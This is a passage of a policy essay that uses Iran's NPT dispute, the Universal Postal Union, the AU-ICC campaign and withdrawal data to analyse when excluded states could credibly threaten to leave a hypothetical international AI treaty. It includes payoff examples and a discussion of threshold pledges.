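On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. During that twelve-day war, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA but did not require it to leave the NPT. The law set conditions for resuming cooperation, including safety for nuclear sites and scientists and respect for Iran's claimed right to enrich uranium. Al-Manar's *نواب إيرانيون يطالبون بإدراج مشاريع الانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, which relays an Iranian news agency, reports that 221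 of the 223 members present voted for the law.

Iran has since let inspectors visit undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. The IAEA therefore does not know what has happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60% purity, compared with about 90% for weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site.

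Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (AFP in Khaleej Times, 2026) mentions further strikes on nuclear facilities during this second war. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the fighting and gave themselves sixty days to negotiate a final agreement, but they had not reached one when the period ended on 17 August.

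On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. The referral opens the way to new sanctions, but both countries can veto them, according to AP's report in The Siasat Daily, *IAEA refers Iran to UN Security Council for 1st time*. Iran had warned two days earlier that it would retaliate if the resolution passed. The first reaction from its mission to the IAEA was angry but did not mention retaliation, according to The Straits Times.

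Ten days after the vote, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its decision would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that his conditions for ending the war were an end to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of the American naval blockade.

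Members of parliament were more eager to leave. They had registered ten withdrawal proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, citing Al Jazeera. Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security committee, said parliament would quickly pass the necessary law once the state had decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Parliament was fairly clearly waiting for someone else to decide. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, also asked the authorities to discuss withdrawal.

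The government had still not acted by 23 November. TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that day that the ministry had received no decision to withdraw and that Iran remained a party for the time being. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* also reports no sign that Iran had sent a formal notice.

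### What the threats have bought and cost

Iran has gained nothing obvious by threatening to leave. The threats did not stop the UN sanctions of 2006, the return of those sanctions in 2025, two military campaigns, the second referral or the blockade.

Iran may have gained some time. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but put off reporting it to the Security Council three times, and did so only after fifteen months, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article. Governments that wanted inspectors back had a reason not to give Iran an excuse to leave. But they may also have been waiting for diplomacy to work, or have seen little point in a referral that Russia and China could make useless. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the eventual referral "an exercise in futility" for that reason. The board made the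 referral even though the debate over withdrawal continued.

Western governments might have demanded more of Iran, or demanded it sooner, if they had felt certain that it would stay. A defender of the threats could say that this unseen restraint was their main effect. Nobody can rule this out, but the effect would have to be fairly weak, given how much pressure Iran has faced anyway.

Iran's threat to leave is weaker than it was in early 2025, because Iran has already done much of what other governments would fear from a withdrawal. It has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites and stopped accounting for its uranium while remaining a member. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections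 resume* (2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Leaving would still matter, because it would end Iran's legal promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and its duty to accept inspections at the remaining sites.

The same could happen to the forty states. If they responded to a missed deadline by shutting inspectors out of their data centres, the incumbents would lose much of the safety regime at once. The incumbents would then have less left to lose if the states later threatened to withdraw.

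Iran also has reasons to stay. Its most powerful supporters at the IAEA want it in the treaty. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia was not interested in Iran leaving, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*. Russia and China joined Iran in calling the September referral legally baseless, an argument that would be harder to make if Iran had left. Membership also strengthens Iran's complaint about the attacks. In September, Iran asked the IAEA's general conference to consider prohibiting attacks on nuclear sites under safeguards, NIAC reports. It would have a weaker claim to that protection if it ended the safeguards by leaving.

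Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not leave the treaty, citing instructions from higher officials, and that in his opinion it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. According to his remarks in Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), even announcing withdrawal or debating it in parliament could do Iran further harm. Building a weapon before leaving would break the treaty, but a country that announces its exit before it has one gives its enemies three months' warning and a new argument for attacking. The harm from such threats is hard to measure in Iran's case because its missing uranium is already a stronger argument for attacking than anything its parliament could say.

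The danger to the forty during the notice period would be economic. The incumbents could stop selling them chips on the day the notices arrived, while the forty would remain bound by the training limit for another three months.

Iran's bargaining with the United States has mostly been about things other than leaving the NPT. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* cites Reuters reports that Washington demanded an end to enrichment and the removal of enriched uranium from the country, and that Tehran offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas. Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026) reports that on 1 December Iran's parliament speaker, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, threatened action over the blockade, saying that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody else would. This was probably a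 more frightening threat than leaving the NPT, because it would hurt other countries immediately.

Some Iranians seem to have noticed that a threat loses force if it isn't carried out. An organisation of academics sent parliament a bill under which Iran would leave the NPT automatically, without a further vote, if anyone attacked its nuclear sites. Its head said this would create deterrence and avoid the difficulty of assembling parliament after an attack, according to *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA. Iran has suffered two rounds of attacks without leaving, so an ordinary promise to leave after the next one might not convince anybody.

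### How far the comparison goes

North Korea and Iran each acted alone, so neither case shows what happens when many members threaten to leave together. The IAEA had also found both in violation of their safeguards obligations, so other governments could treat talk of withdrawal as an attempt to escape inspection. The forty, by contrast, would have kept their promises and could ask the incumbents to do the same.

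Late access was a secondary grievance in both cases. The American reactors were behind schedule when North Korea left, and Iran has long complained about being denied peaceful nuclear technology. But North Korea's two notices of withdrawal followed disputes over inspections and secret weapons work, and Iran's latest threats followed a war. If the United States had delivered the reactors on time, North Korea might still have wanted a bomb. Incumbents could satisfy the forty much more easily, if access is what the forty really want, because the incumbents would already have agreed to provide it.

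The forty's good record would make their threat to leave less alarming. Other governments took North Korea and Iran seriously because inspectors could not account for some of their plutonium and enriched uranium. If the forty had complied fully, inspectors would have confirmed that none of them had trained a model above the limit. The incumbents would then have less reason to distrust the forty, but also less reason to fear what they might do after leaving.

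## When is a single state's threat to leave believed?

An excluded state probably has a legal right to leave, but having that right doesn't convince anyone that it will use it. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely. A threat to leave is *credible* if the incumbents expect the state to leave unless they provide the promised access. The simplest case is a threat by one of the forty states acting alone.

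### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain and try to improve it from inside, which he called *voice*. The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas apply this distinction to states in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). For states, voice includes debating, voting, making backroom deals and using whatever flexibility the rules allow. They find that states often exit when these methods fail, and describe exit as brinkmanship because it makes the other members consider whether losing a member would be worse for them than changing the institution.

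A state that threatens to leave is still a member making a complaint, but it has added a penalty for ignoring that complaint. Threatening to leave may appeal most to states that have little influence otherwise. *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* (2025), a book covering more than 120 such threats, links them partly to states' inability to exert influence or to prevail in majority decisions. An excluded state would have little influence under Forethought's draft treaty, because the founding members can settle the main questions about access by themselves.

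### Three conditions

Let S be the value to the state of staying in the agreement without the promised access, and A the value of staying and receiving that access. Let L, the state's *outside option*, be the value of leaving after subtracting the losses from retaliation and damaged reputation.

A state's threat to leave is believable only if leaving would be better for it than staying without access (L > S). Otherwise the state would hurt itself by carrying out the threat, and incumbents who know this can ignore the threat.

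Staying with access must also be better for the state than leaving (A > L). If it isn't, the state will leave even if the incumbents deliver access, so they have no reason to deliver it. The United States faced this doubt with North Korea, which may have wanted a bomb more than anything Washington could offer. Together, the two conditions require leaving to be better than the state's present position but worse than staying with the promised access.

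The last condition is that the incumbents expect to lose more from the state's exit than from delivering access. Let E be their loss if the state leaves, D their loss if they deliver access, and p the probability they think there is that the state will leave if they keep withholding it. They should deliver only if p × E > D. A state can therefore fully intend to leave and still get nothing, because the incumbents would rather lose it than deliver access.

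### An example with numbers

Suppose staying without access is worth 2 to the state and staying with access is worth 10. If it left, the state would gain 4 from being free to train whatever models it liked but lose 3 in trade and reputation, so leaving would be worth 1. These numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

At this point the threat isn't credible, because 1 is less than 2. The state dislikes the delay, but it still benefits from the other parties' restraint and would be worse off outside the agreement.

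Now suppose the delay continues. The state's companies lose customers to foreign competitors with better models, and the training limit prevents them from catching up. The value of staying without access falls to 0. Leaving is still worth 1, so the threat is now credible. Staying with access would be worth 10, so delivering access would persuade the state to stay.

Suppose also that the incumbents would lose 6 by delivering access and 20 if the state left. They should deliver if they think the chance of exit, p, is above 30%, because 20p is then greater than 6. If they think it is only 20%, their expected loss from withholding access is 4, so they will withhold it.

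The incumbents would have to estimate the probability that the state will leave, because they would be unsure of its payoffs, especially how much it minds losing trade and reputation. For example, leaving might be worth 1 to the state if that loss is 3, but −1 if the loss is 5, in which case the state will stay. The incumbents should then deliver the promised access if they think the chance that the loss is 3 is above 30%.

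A state that threatens to leave has a reason to claim that it could easily bear the loss, whether or not that is true. The incumbents know this, so they will probably discount what it says and look for actions that a bluffing government would be reluctant to take. The state could sign contracts with another chip supplier or pass the domestic law it needs to leave. It could also send formal notice, though this is weaker evidence if the state can take it back without consequence.

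The calculation also assumes that access would definitely keep the state in the agreement. If access only lowers the chance of exit from 50% to 25%, it reduces the incumbents' expected loss by a quarter of 20, or 5. They would lose 6 by delivering access, so they should keep withholding it, even though they think the state is quite likely to leave.

Incumbents may also be able to defeat a threat while giving up less than they promised. They could offer an older model or a small shipment of chips that raises the value of staying from 0 to 1.5. The state would then stay, because leaving is worth only 1, even though it would receive far less than the 10 it was promised. Incumbents could also announce heavier trade penalties for leaving. A state whose threat is only just credible should probably expect such a response.

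Delay can also weaken the state's threat, because its chips go out of date while it waits. Its gain from freedom might fall from 4 to 2, and after subtracting the loss of 3, leaving would be worth −1. The state would then be unhappy inside the agreement but worse off outside it, so its threat would fail again.

The state's threat may therefore be credible only briefly, or never. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries losing power relative to others are more likely to leave international organisations, which they explain by the prospect of weaker bargaining power later. Rising countries have more reason to wait. An excluded state with ageing chips resembles a declining power in this respect. It has a reason to threaten early, but at that point it may still be getting too much from the agreement for anyone to believe the threat.

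### What does leaving cost the state that leaves?

The threat in the example depends heavily on the 3 the state would lose in trade and reputation. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt measures one part of this loss, using a dataset of multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. From 1945 to 2010, states ratified such treaties 74,255 times but left them unilaterally, while other parties remained bound, only 572 times.

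Schmidt focuses on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because one exit can make others expect more exits. He compares how often the treaty's other members ratified agreements with the leaver before and after it left, and uses countries outside the treaty as a comparison group. Over the seven years after an exit, the members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the leaver. Countries outside the treaty did not react similarly.

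Schmidt's explanation is that the state that left broke a promise to the members but not to outsiders. If leaving only showed that a state was unreliable, outsiders should become more cautious too, since they also know that it left. France's 1966 exit from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces fits his account. The other members knew that France intended to leave, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it.

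A fall of 7.9% is fairly small. Members that would have ratified fifty agreements with the leaver would instead ratify about forty-six. This alone probably wouldn't stop a government that badly needed access to AI. But Schmidt finds larger effects when an exit gets more public attention or does more harm to the other members. He also finds that the damage spreads to unrelated subjects only after exits from security and economic agreements, and an AI agreement would be both. The members would include the incumbents and the other thirty-nine excluded states, so a state leaving alone could damage its relations with countries that shared its complaint.

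Leaving an organisation seems to have similar effects. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) associates withdrawal with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that leave are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But the paper finds that states leaving economic organisations suffered only limited material losses on average.

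That average may mislead an excluded state. As the authors point out, states choose when to leave, and presumably they do so more often when they expect to lose little. The average therefore omits states that stayed because leaving would have ruined their economies. Some leavers can also get the same benefits elsewhere. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cite research by Peinhardt and Wellhausen showing that states that left investment treaties kept most of their legal protections through overlapping treaties. An excluded state that could manage with openly available models would be in a similar position, but one that needed the newest chips might have nowhere else to buy them.

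So the reputational part of the loss may be modest, but the lost trade could be very large if the incumbents stopped selling chips to the leaver. The incumbents have a good deal of control over the lost trade. They can make a threat to leave less credible by convincing the state that they would retaliate, though retaliating would also reduce their own sales.

### How often do states carry out their threats?

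To estimate p, incumbents might start with how often other states have carried out their threats. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also compiled the largest dataset on withdrawals, which covers 198 countries and 534 organisations. They searched news archives for reports of countries leaving international organisations and added information from the organisations' own archives and other sources. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), they say they combined statistical tests with six case studies based largely on fieldwork and interviews with policymakers.

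They found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. In a summary for the political science site Good Authority, they add that 127 countries left at least one organisation, and that about two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate some change. They counted only formal organisations, meaning those with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. This leaves out treaties with no permanent headquarters, such as the New START arms control treaty between the United States and Russia. An AI agreement with its own inspection agency would probably count.

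Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that "by some calculations" states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. An incumbent might conclude that these threats are bluffs and that it can safely ignore the next one.

A threat that a state doesn't carry out is not necessarily a bluff, because a state also stays when its threat succeeds. If a state sincerely intends to leave unless it gets access, and the incumbents believe it and provide that access, the state remains a member. In the data, this looks the same as a bluff in which the state got nothing and stayed anyway. If every threat were perfectly credible and every demand worth granting, states would never carry out their threats.

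Two American threats illustrate the problem. In 2018 Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO over how the allies shared its costs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that other members then sped up their plans to spend 2% of national income on defence, and the United States stayed. Trump also threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union that year, and the United States stayed after getting lower costs. Both threats are among the 90%, and Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas present them as successful bargaining. The NATO case is fairly close to an excluded state's complaint, since the allies had already agreed on the 2% target in 2014. But few excluded states would matter to an AI agreement as much as the United States matters to NATO.

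States also drop their threats for reasons unrelated to bluffing or success. In Khan's interview *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"* (2025), Vabulas says that countries pull back because of a change of heart, a change of government or some progress in their talks. A new government may not want to leave even if the old one did.

To estimate p, the incumbents need to know how often states leave after the other side refuses their demand, which the 90% figure does not show. If states carried out ten of 100 threats and none of the 100 won a concession, they left after 10% of refusals. If fifty of the threats won a concession and those states stayed, states left after ten of the fifty refusals, or 20%. The share reaches the 30% in the example only if about 67 of the 100 threats succeeded, which seems high, but the brief gives no overall success rate to check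 this against.

Even a correct average could mislead. The other side may have given in mainly to the threats it found most convincing, leaving more bluffs than usual among those it refused. Some leaders also talk about leaving to please voters, and would be content if nothing happened. An incumbent facing a particular government would do better to study that government's reasons for leaving.

The 90% figure is uncertain too. In the interview, Vabulas gives it as 80% and counts even an announced withdrawal as a threat until the waiting period ends. By contrast, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, in *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, count more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits in 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. If every exit followed a threat, states carried out roughly four in ten threats. The share may be lower, since some states could have left without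 threatening first. Researchers probably also differ in what they count as a threat, which would affect the share because angry remarks by ministers are much more common than formal warnings.

About half of the states that leave an organisation return to it. The United States left the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, under President Ronald Reagan, came back in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and has since announced a third departure for the end of 2026. If leaving is often temporary, the leaver loses less than it would in a permanent break, which makes threats easier to believe. But the other members also have less reason to make concessions, since they can hope that the state will come back. The incumbents in an AI agreement would have less reason to find a likely return reassuring, because a state could train a model above the limit during its absence and still have it when it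 returned.

### When do threats change anything?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2023 article, *When Do Withdrawal Threats Achieve Reform in Intergovernmental Organizations?*, examines the conditions under which such threats succeed. Their 2026 brief describes these conditions only as "quite nuanced", but it suggests some of them. A threat gives a state leverage when the other members face a real possibility of having to continue without that state. A state that threatens too often gets a reputation for making empty threats, as Iran may have done after more than twenty years of hints about leaving the NPT. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that exit alone rarely leads to deep changes in an organisation, so a narrow demand, such as delivery of access already promised, may have a better chance than a demand for new voting rules.

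Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) reach compatible conclusions from case studies of regional organisations. They find that whether an organisation changes depends partly on how much pressure a threat or exit creates, and also on outside events and how power and preferences are distributed among its members. These changes often strengthen the organisation. An excluded state might therefore get a stricter agreement instead of better access, for example if the other members responded by making it harder to leave.

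### The Universal Postal Union

The clearest success by a single state is the American threat to leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that sets the rules for international mail, including what one country's postal service pays another to deliver its letters and small parcels. The Trump administration objected that the rates let Chinese sellers send goods to American customers too cheaply. In October 2018 it gave a year's notice that the United States would leave. At a special meeting in September 2019, the members agreed to let the United States start setting its own rates the following year, and the administration withdrew the notice before it took effect.

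The three conditions help to explain this result. The United States had a plausible outside option, because it could have made separate arrangements with other countries' postal services, which all needed to reach American addresses. It also had reason to stay if its demands were met, since leaving risked disrupting its own mail. The other members had a lot to lose, because the United States handled about half of the world's mail, according to The Daily Signal. Its formal notice also gave them a deadline for deciding.

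It is harder to say how much of the result came from the threat. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Victory at the Universal Postal Union* treats the result as proof that threatening to withdraw or to withhold money works, but Heritage is a conservative think tank that was defending the administration's approach. The Daily Signal's version of the same commentary mentions that the United States also spent months explaining its concerns to other countries and winning their support. In Hirschman's terms, the United States was using voice as well as threatening exit. The threat probably made other governments take the complaint more seriously, but it may not have been enough without the diplomacy.

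Many members could also agree at little cost to themselves, because higher rates for sending parcels to the United States mainly hurt countries that sent a lot of them, above all China. In an AI agreement, by contrast, the incumbents would both decide whether to provide access and bear most of the burden of providing it.

### Could a weak state do the same?

A small country could have sent the UPU the same notice, but its threat would have been hard to believe because leaving would have required new arrangements with almost every other country. Most of those countries could also have ignored it with little harm to themselves, since they would hardly have noticed the small country's absence.

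Most countries are small in this sense. *The power of the "weak" and international organizations* points out that the four largest economies produce over half of the world's output and the largest fifteen produce over three-quarters. Each of the others can offer the incumbents only a small market. Suppose the incumbents would lose 2 instead of 20 if one of these states left the AI agreement. They would still lose 6 by delivering access, so they would refuse even if they were certain that the state would leave. Giving notice or passing a law could make them more certain of its departure without increasing their loss.

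Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one state's exit does not usually lead others to leave, though others are more likely to follow when the departing state is economically or politically powerful. A weak state acting alone would therefore struggle to persuade the incumbents that its exit would start a wave of others and put the whole agreement at risk.

A state can be weak in general but important to a particular agreement. In 1959 the Netherlands, which had a whaling fleet, left the International Whaling Commission in a dispute over quotas, and returned in 1962 after the commission made reforms. The Dutch exit may not have caused the reforms, since Britain and Japan had also threatened to leave. Still, a country with whaling ships could do more damage outside the commission than its size would suggest. The AI equivalent would be a small country that has unusually large data centres or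 is home to a company that makes an essential part for chips.

Timing may help states that have no such asset. In a study of World Bank reforms from 1944 to 2018, Carnegie and Clark (2020) find that international organisations tend to reward their main shareholders' allies in normal times. When an organisation is performing badly, it makes concessions to non-allies to prevent unrest or exit. These countries are not necessarily weak, and the concessions were not necessarily responses to explicit threats. But the finding suggests that an excluded state should press its demand when the safety regime is already in trouble, perhaps after inspectors have missed a serious violation. The incumbents might then make concessions to prevent even a small departure that they would normally ignore. At other times, a weak state would probably need to persuade others to leave with it.

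## Can many states make the threat together?

A group of weak states can threaten a loss that none of them could cause alone, but combining gains them nothing if the losses simply add up. In the last example, the incumbents refused one weak state because they would lose 6 if they gave it access and only 2 if it left. With forty such states, they would lose 240 if they gave them all access and 80 if they all left, so they would still refuse.

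Making the threat together helps states if forty exits would do the incumbents far more than forty times the harm of one, or if giving forty states access would cost far less than forty times the cost of giving it to one. Both are plausible. Inspectors can probably work around one missing country, but if forty are missing, they may have little idea who is training what. And once the incumbents have built a secure way to serve ten governments, adding an eleventh may cost little.

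### What a state gains by leaving in company

Leaving with others should also reduce the punishment each state receives, because the incumbents' companies would hardly miss one small customer but would notice the loss of forty. In the earlier example, staying without access was worth 2 to a state and leaving was worth only 1, a gain of 4 minus 3 in lost trade and reputation. If a state expects to lose only 1 when it leaves with the other thirty-nine, leaving is worth 3. That is better than staying, so a threat that wasn't credible from one state becomes credible from the group.

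Leaving together would also limit the damage to diplomatic relations, if Schmidt is right that it comes from the treaty's remaining members and not from outsiders. A state that leaves a 42-party agreement by itself risks offending the other 41 members. If all forty excluded states leave together, each risks offending only the two incumbents. But those two sell the chips, so the benefit is smaller than it would be if all 41 relationships mattered equally.

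The effect of leaving together on who gets blamed is harder to measure. Other governments may assume that a state leaving alone has something to hide, but if forty states leave and cite the same missed deadline, more governments will presumably ask why the incumbents missed it.

But a state that leaves alone still benefits from the restraint of the other thirty-nine, which the group would lose by leaving together. If that restraint is worth 2 to each state, a joint exit is worth only 1, and all forty would be better off staying, even without access. The incumbents might then doubt that the group would leave.

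### Why each state would rather that others took the risk

If the incumbents give in, they may give access to every party, including those that never joined the threat. A government that stayed quiet would then get the full benefit without angering anyone. If the incumbents refuse, that government is still in good standing and may be the first to receive favours. Each of the forty governments therefore has a reason to praise the joint letter without signing it.

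A government also has to worry that too few others will follow it out of the agreement. If it announces its departure and only three others follow, it is in nearly the same position as a state that left alone.

A *threshold pledge* addresses this second worry. It is a promise to give notice of withdrawal only if a stated number of other states do so too, so no government has to go first or leave with too few others. The pledge is less effective against the temptation to stay quiet. If 40 states are willing and only 25 are needed, each can hope to be one of the 15 that don't take part. A higher threshold removes that hope, because one state's refusal may defeat the whole effort, but it also means that fewer refusals are enough to break the group.

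### How the threshold changes the odds

Suppose all 40 states pledge to give notice as soon as 25 of them confirm that they are ready. Each would still send its own notice, as the law requires. To block the pledge, the incumbents must win over 16 states, leaving only 24 willing. If the threshold is 35, they need to win over only 6.

If N states sign and the threshold is k, the incumbents must win over N − k + 1 of them, so raising the threshold by one reduces the number they need by one. The table assumes forty signatories and an invented cost to the incumbents of 6 for each state they satisfy. Giving access to all forty would cost 240.

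| Threshold | Smallest exit that could follow | States needed to block it | Cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 31 | 186 |
| 25 | 25 | 16 | 96 |
| 35 | 35 | 6 | 36 |
| 40 | 40 | 1 | 6 |

If the incumbents win over none of the forty governments, all forty leave under any of these thresholds. The threshold only sets the smallest exit that the pledge can produce. A threshold of 40 guarantees the most damage if the pledge takes effect, but the incumbents can keep it from taking effect by satisfying one government.

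A threshold of ten is very hard to block, but it may not worry the incumbents, who could decide that they can do without ten weak states. Leaving with only nine others also gives each signatory little protection. If each state would still lose 2.5 through retaliation, leaving would be worth 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets by staying. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms, and others might sign without intending to leave.

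The forty states should probably choose the lowest threshold at which leaving would still badly hurt the incumbents and protect the states that leave. That threshold depends on facts the states would have to guess, such as how many would have to leave before inspection stopped being useful.

### Buying off a few instead of delivering to all

In the table, blocking the pledge always costs less than giving every state access. The same holds for any threshold above one if each state costs the same to satisfy. A threshold pledge can therefore make it more costly to ignore the forty states, but it cannot by itself make giving all of them access the cheapest response.

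The gap narrows if later deliveries cost less than earlier ones. A model that sixteen governments already use is hard to keep secret, so letting in another twenty-four may add little risk. Suppose the first sixteen states cost 6 each and every later one costs 1, so that delivering to all forty costs 120. If the threshold is 25, buying off sixteen states costs 96, which saves the incumbents only 24 and leaves them with two dozen angry partners. They might decide the saving isn't worth it. If the threshold is 35, buying off six states costs 36 and saves 84, which is much more tempting.

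The incumbents may also be able to break the pledge with smaller offers than a state that trusts it would accept. Such a state can expect 3 from leaving with the others, so it will want an offer worth more than that. A state that expects the pledge to collapse will compare the offer with the 2 it gets from staying without access, and may settle for an older model. This expectation can spread, because each government that seems to be negotiating privately gives the others a reason to do the same. If the threshold is 35 and five states have already accepted offers, the sixth to accept decides the outcome. The incumbents can make the same offer to all 35 remaining states and take whichever accepts first, which makes it hard for any one of them to hold out for more.

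Every state also counts equally toward the pledge, so the incumbents would start with the states that are easiest to satisfy. Sixteen small countries may need very few chips in total. The coalition could require certain important members to take part, perhaps one whose companies make an essential chip component, but that member's government could then block the pledge by itself.

One defence would be a rule that no member accepts early access unless the incumbents offer it to all forty on the same terms. This would be hard to police because the incumbents could instead reward a government with a discount on chips or with aid unrelated to AI.

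Buying off members has drawbacks for the incumbents too. The states left out could form a new pledge with a lower threshold. Other governments might learn that signing a pledge is a good way to be offered early access. The threat would also have partly succeeded, because sixteen states would have received what the agreement promised them, though that would do little for the other twenty-four.

### The African Union and the International Criminal Court

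African governments spent several years threatening to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) together. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity under a treaty called the Rome Statute. In 2016, 34 of the court's 124 members were African, making Africa the largest regional group, according to *The African Union and the International Criminal Court* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016). Until January of that year, every case before the court had concerned an African country, and many African leaders called this bias.

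The campaign for a mass exit began with Kenya. The court had charged two Kenyan politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over the violence that followed the 2007 election, and in 2013 they became president and deputy president. That October, Kenyatta got the African Union (AU) to hold a special summit on mass withdrawal. The summit did not produce one, and Kenya never gave notice, even though both houses of its parliament had voted to leave.

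The AU wanted the UN Security Council to postpone the Kenyan cases, but the Council declined in November, after the summit. On 27 November the court's members made a concession by changing the trial rules. Accused people with high public duties could now ask to have lawyers attend in their place, and could take part in some hearings by video. The British Foreign Office said in *FCO Minister welcomes new ICC rules on attendance in person* (2013) that the changes would help to address Kenyan and AU concerns.

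The timing and the British statement make it likely that the pressure had some effect. The concession was small, since the judges still decided each request and the trials went on. It mainly helped accused people who held high office, such as the two Kenyans leading the campaign, so it looks a little like an attempt to win over the leader of a coalition by giving up little.

If so, it did not work for long. The court dropped its charges against Kenyatta in December 2014 for lack of evidence and ended Ruto's case in April 2016. Kenyatta partly credited the AU's "strong position". The presiding judge in Ruto's case pointed to witness interference and political meddling, a more direct explanation for the trial's collapse. Jeangène Vilmer thinks the court's opponents took the outcome as proof that their hard line was working and were encouraged to continue.

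At Kenyatta's suggestion, an AU summit in January 2016 ordered a plan for collective withdrawal from the court. In April a committee of ministers settled on three demands: immunity for sitting leaders and senior officials, no African cases unless the AU or its courts had referred them, and a weaker prosecutor. If the court's members refused these demands, that would supposedly trigger an exit. Jeangène Vilmer calls the conditions clearly unacceptable and suspects they were meant to justify leaving. Many of the court's supporters would presumably have preferred to lose some members than to exempt presidents from a court meant to try them.

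### Three notices and a strategy

Three governments then gave notice within a month: South Africa on 19 October 2016, Burundi on 27 October and the Gambia on 10 November (Ssenyonjo 2017, *State Withdrawal Notifications from the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*). Ssenyonjo argues that the leaders of Burundi and the Gambia wanted to protect themselves from investigation. South Africa's government had been embarrassed at home when its courts ruled that it should have arrested Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, during a visit. Jeangène Vilmer adds that South Africa, as a leading power in the region, could not let Burundi leave first. The three notices therefore had mostly domestic causes.

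In January 2017 the AU adopted what it called a withdrawal strategy. JURIST's *African Union leaders back leaving ICC* (2017) reported that an earlier document, seen by Reuters, had proposed a coordinated exit unless the court was reformed. Human Rights Watch's *AU's 'ICC Withdrawal Strategy' Less than Meets the Eye* (2017) points out that the adopted text did not call for mass withdrawal. It called for further research on collective withdrawal, "a concept that has not yet been recognized by international law", and for the parties to agree on a timeline for reform, but it proposed no date.

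The African Union's request for research is odd, because no new legal concept was needed. DIPublico's *The African Union’s Collective Withdrawal from the ICC* (2017) explains that the Rome Statute already lets each member leave, and that whether several leave at once is a purely political question. The AU accepted, in the same text as its request, that states would have to withdraw one by one. It also treated withdrawal as a fallback if other efforts failed, which DIPublico reads as an admission that withdrawal was a bargaining chip.

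Most of the strategy concerned reforms, including more African staff at the court and changes to its treaty. The Institute for Security Studies' *The AU's (other) ICC strategy* notes that African governments could pursue several of these reforms only as members of the court. The decision was also not binding. Of the AU's 55 members, 21 did not belong to the court, so they could support an exit without giving anything up.

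Nigeria, Senegal and Cape Verde entered reservations to the whole decision, and Liberia entered one to the paragraph adopting the strategy. Malawi, Tanzania, Tunisia and Zambia asked for more time to study it. DIPublico notes that the other 47 AU members agreed or at least did not openly object. But these eight states were nearly a quarter of the 34 that could leave.

Public statements elsewhere were worse for the campaign. Human Rights Watch lists thirteen African members, including Nigeria, Ghana and the Democratic Republic of Congo, that had reaffirmed their commitment to the court. If the 34 African members had been asked to sign a threshold pledge and these thirteen had meant what they said, at most 21 would have signed, so any higher threshold could not have been met even before anyone offered them anything.

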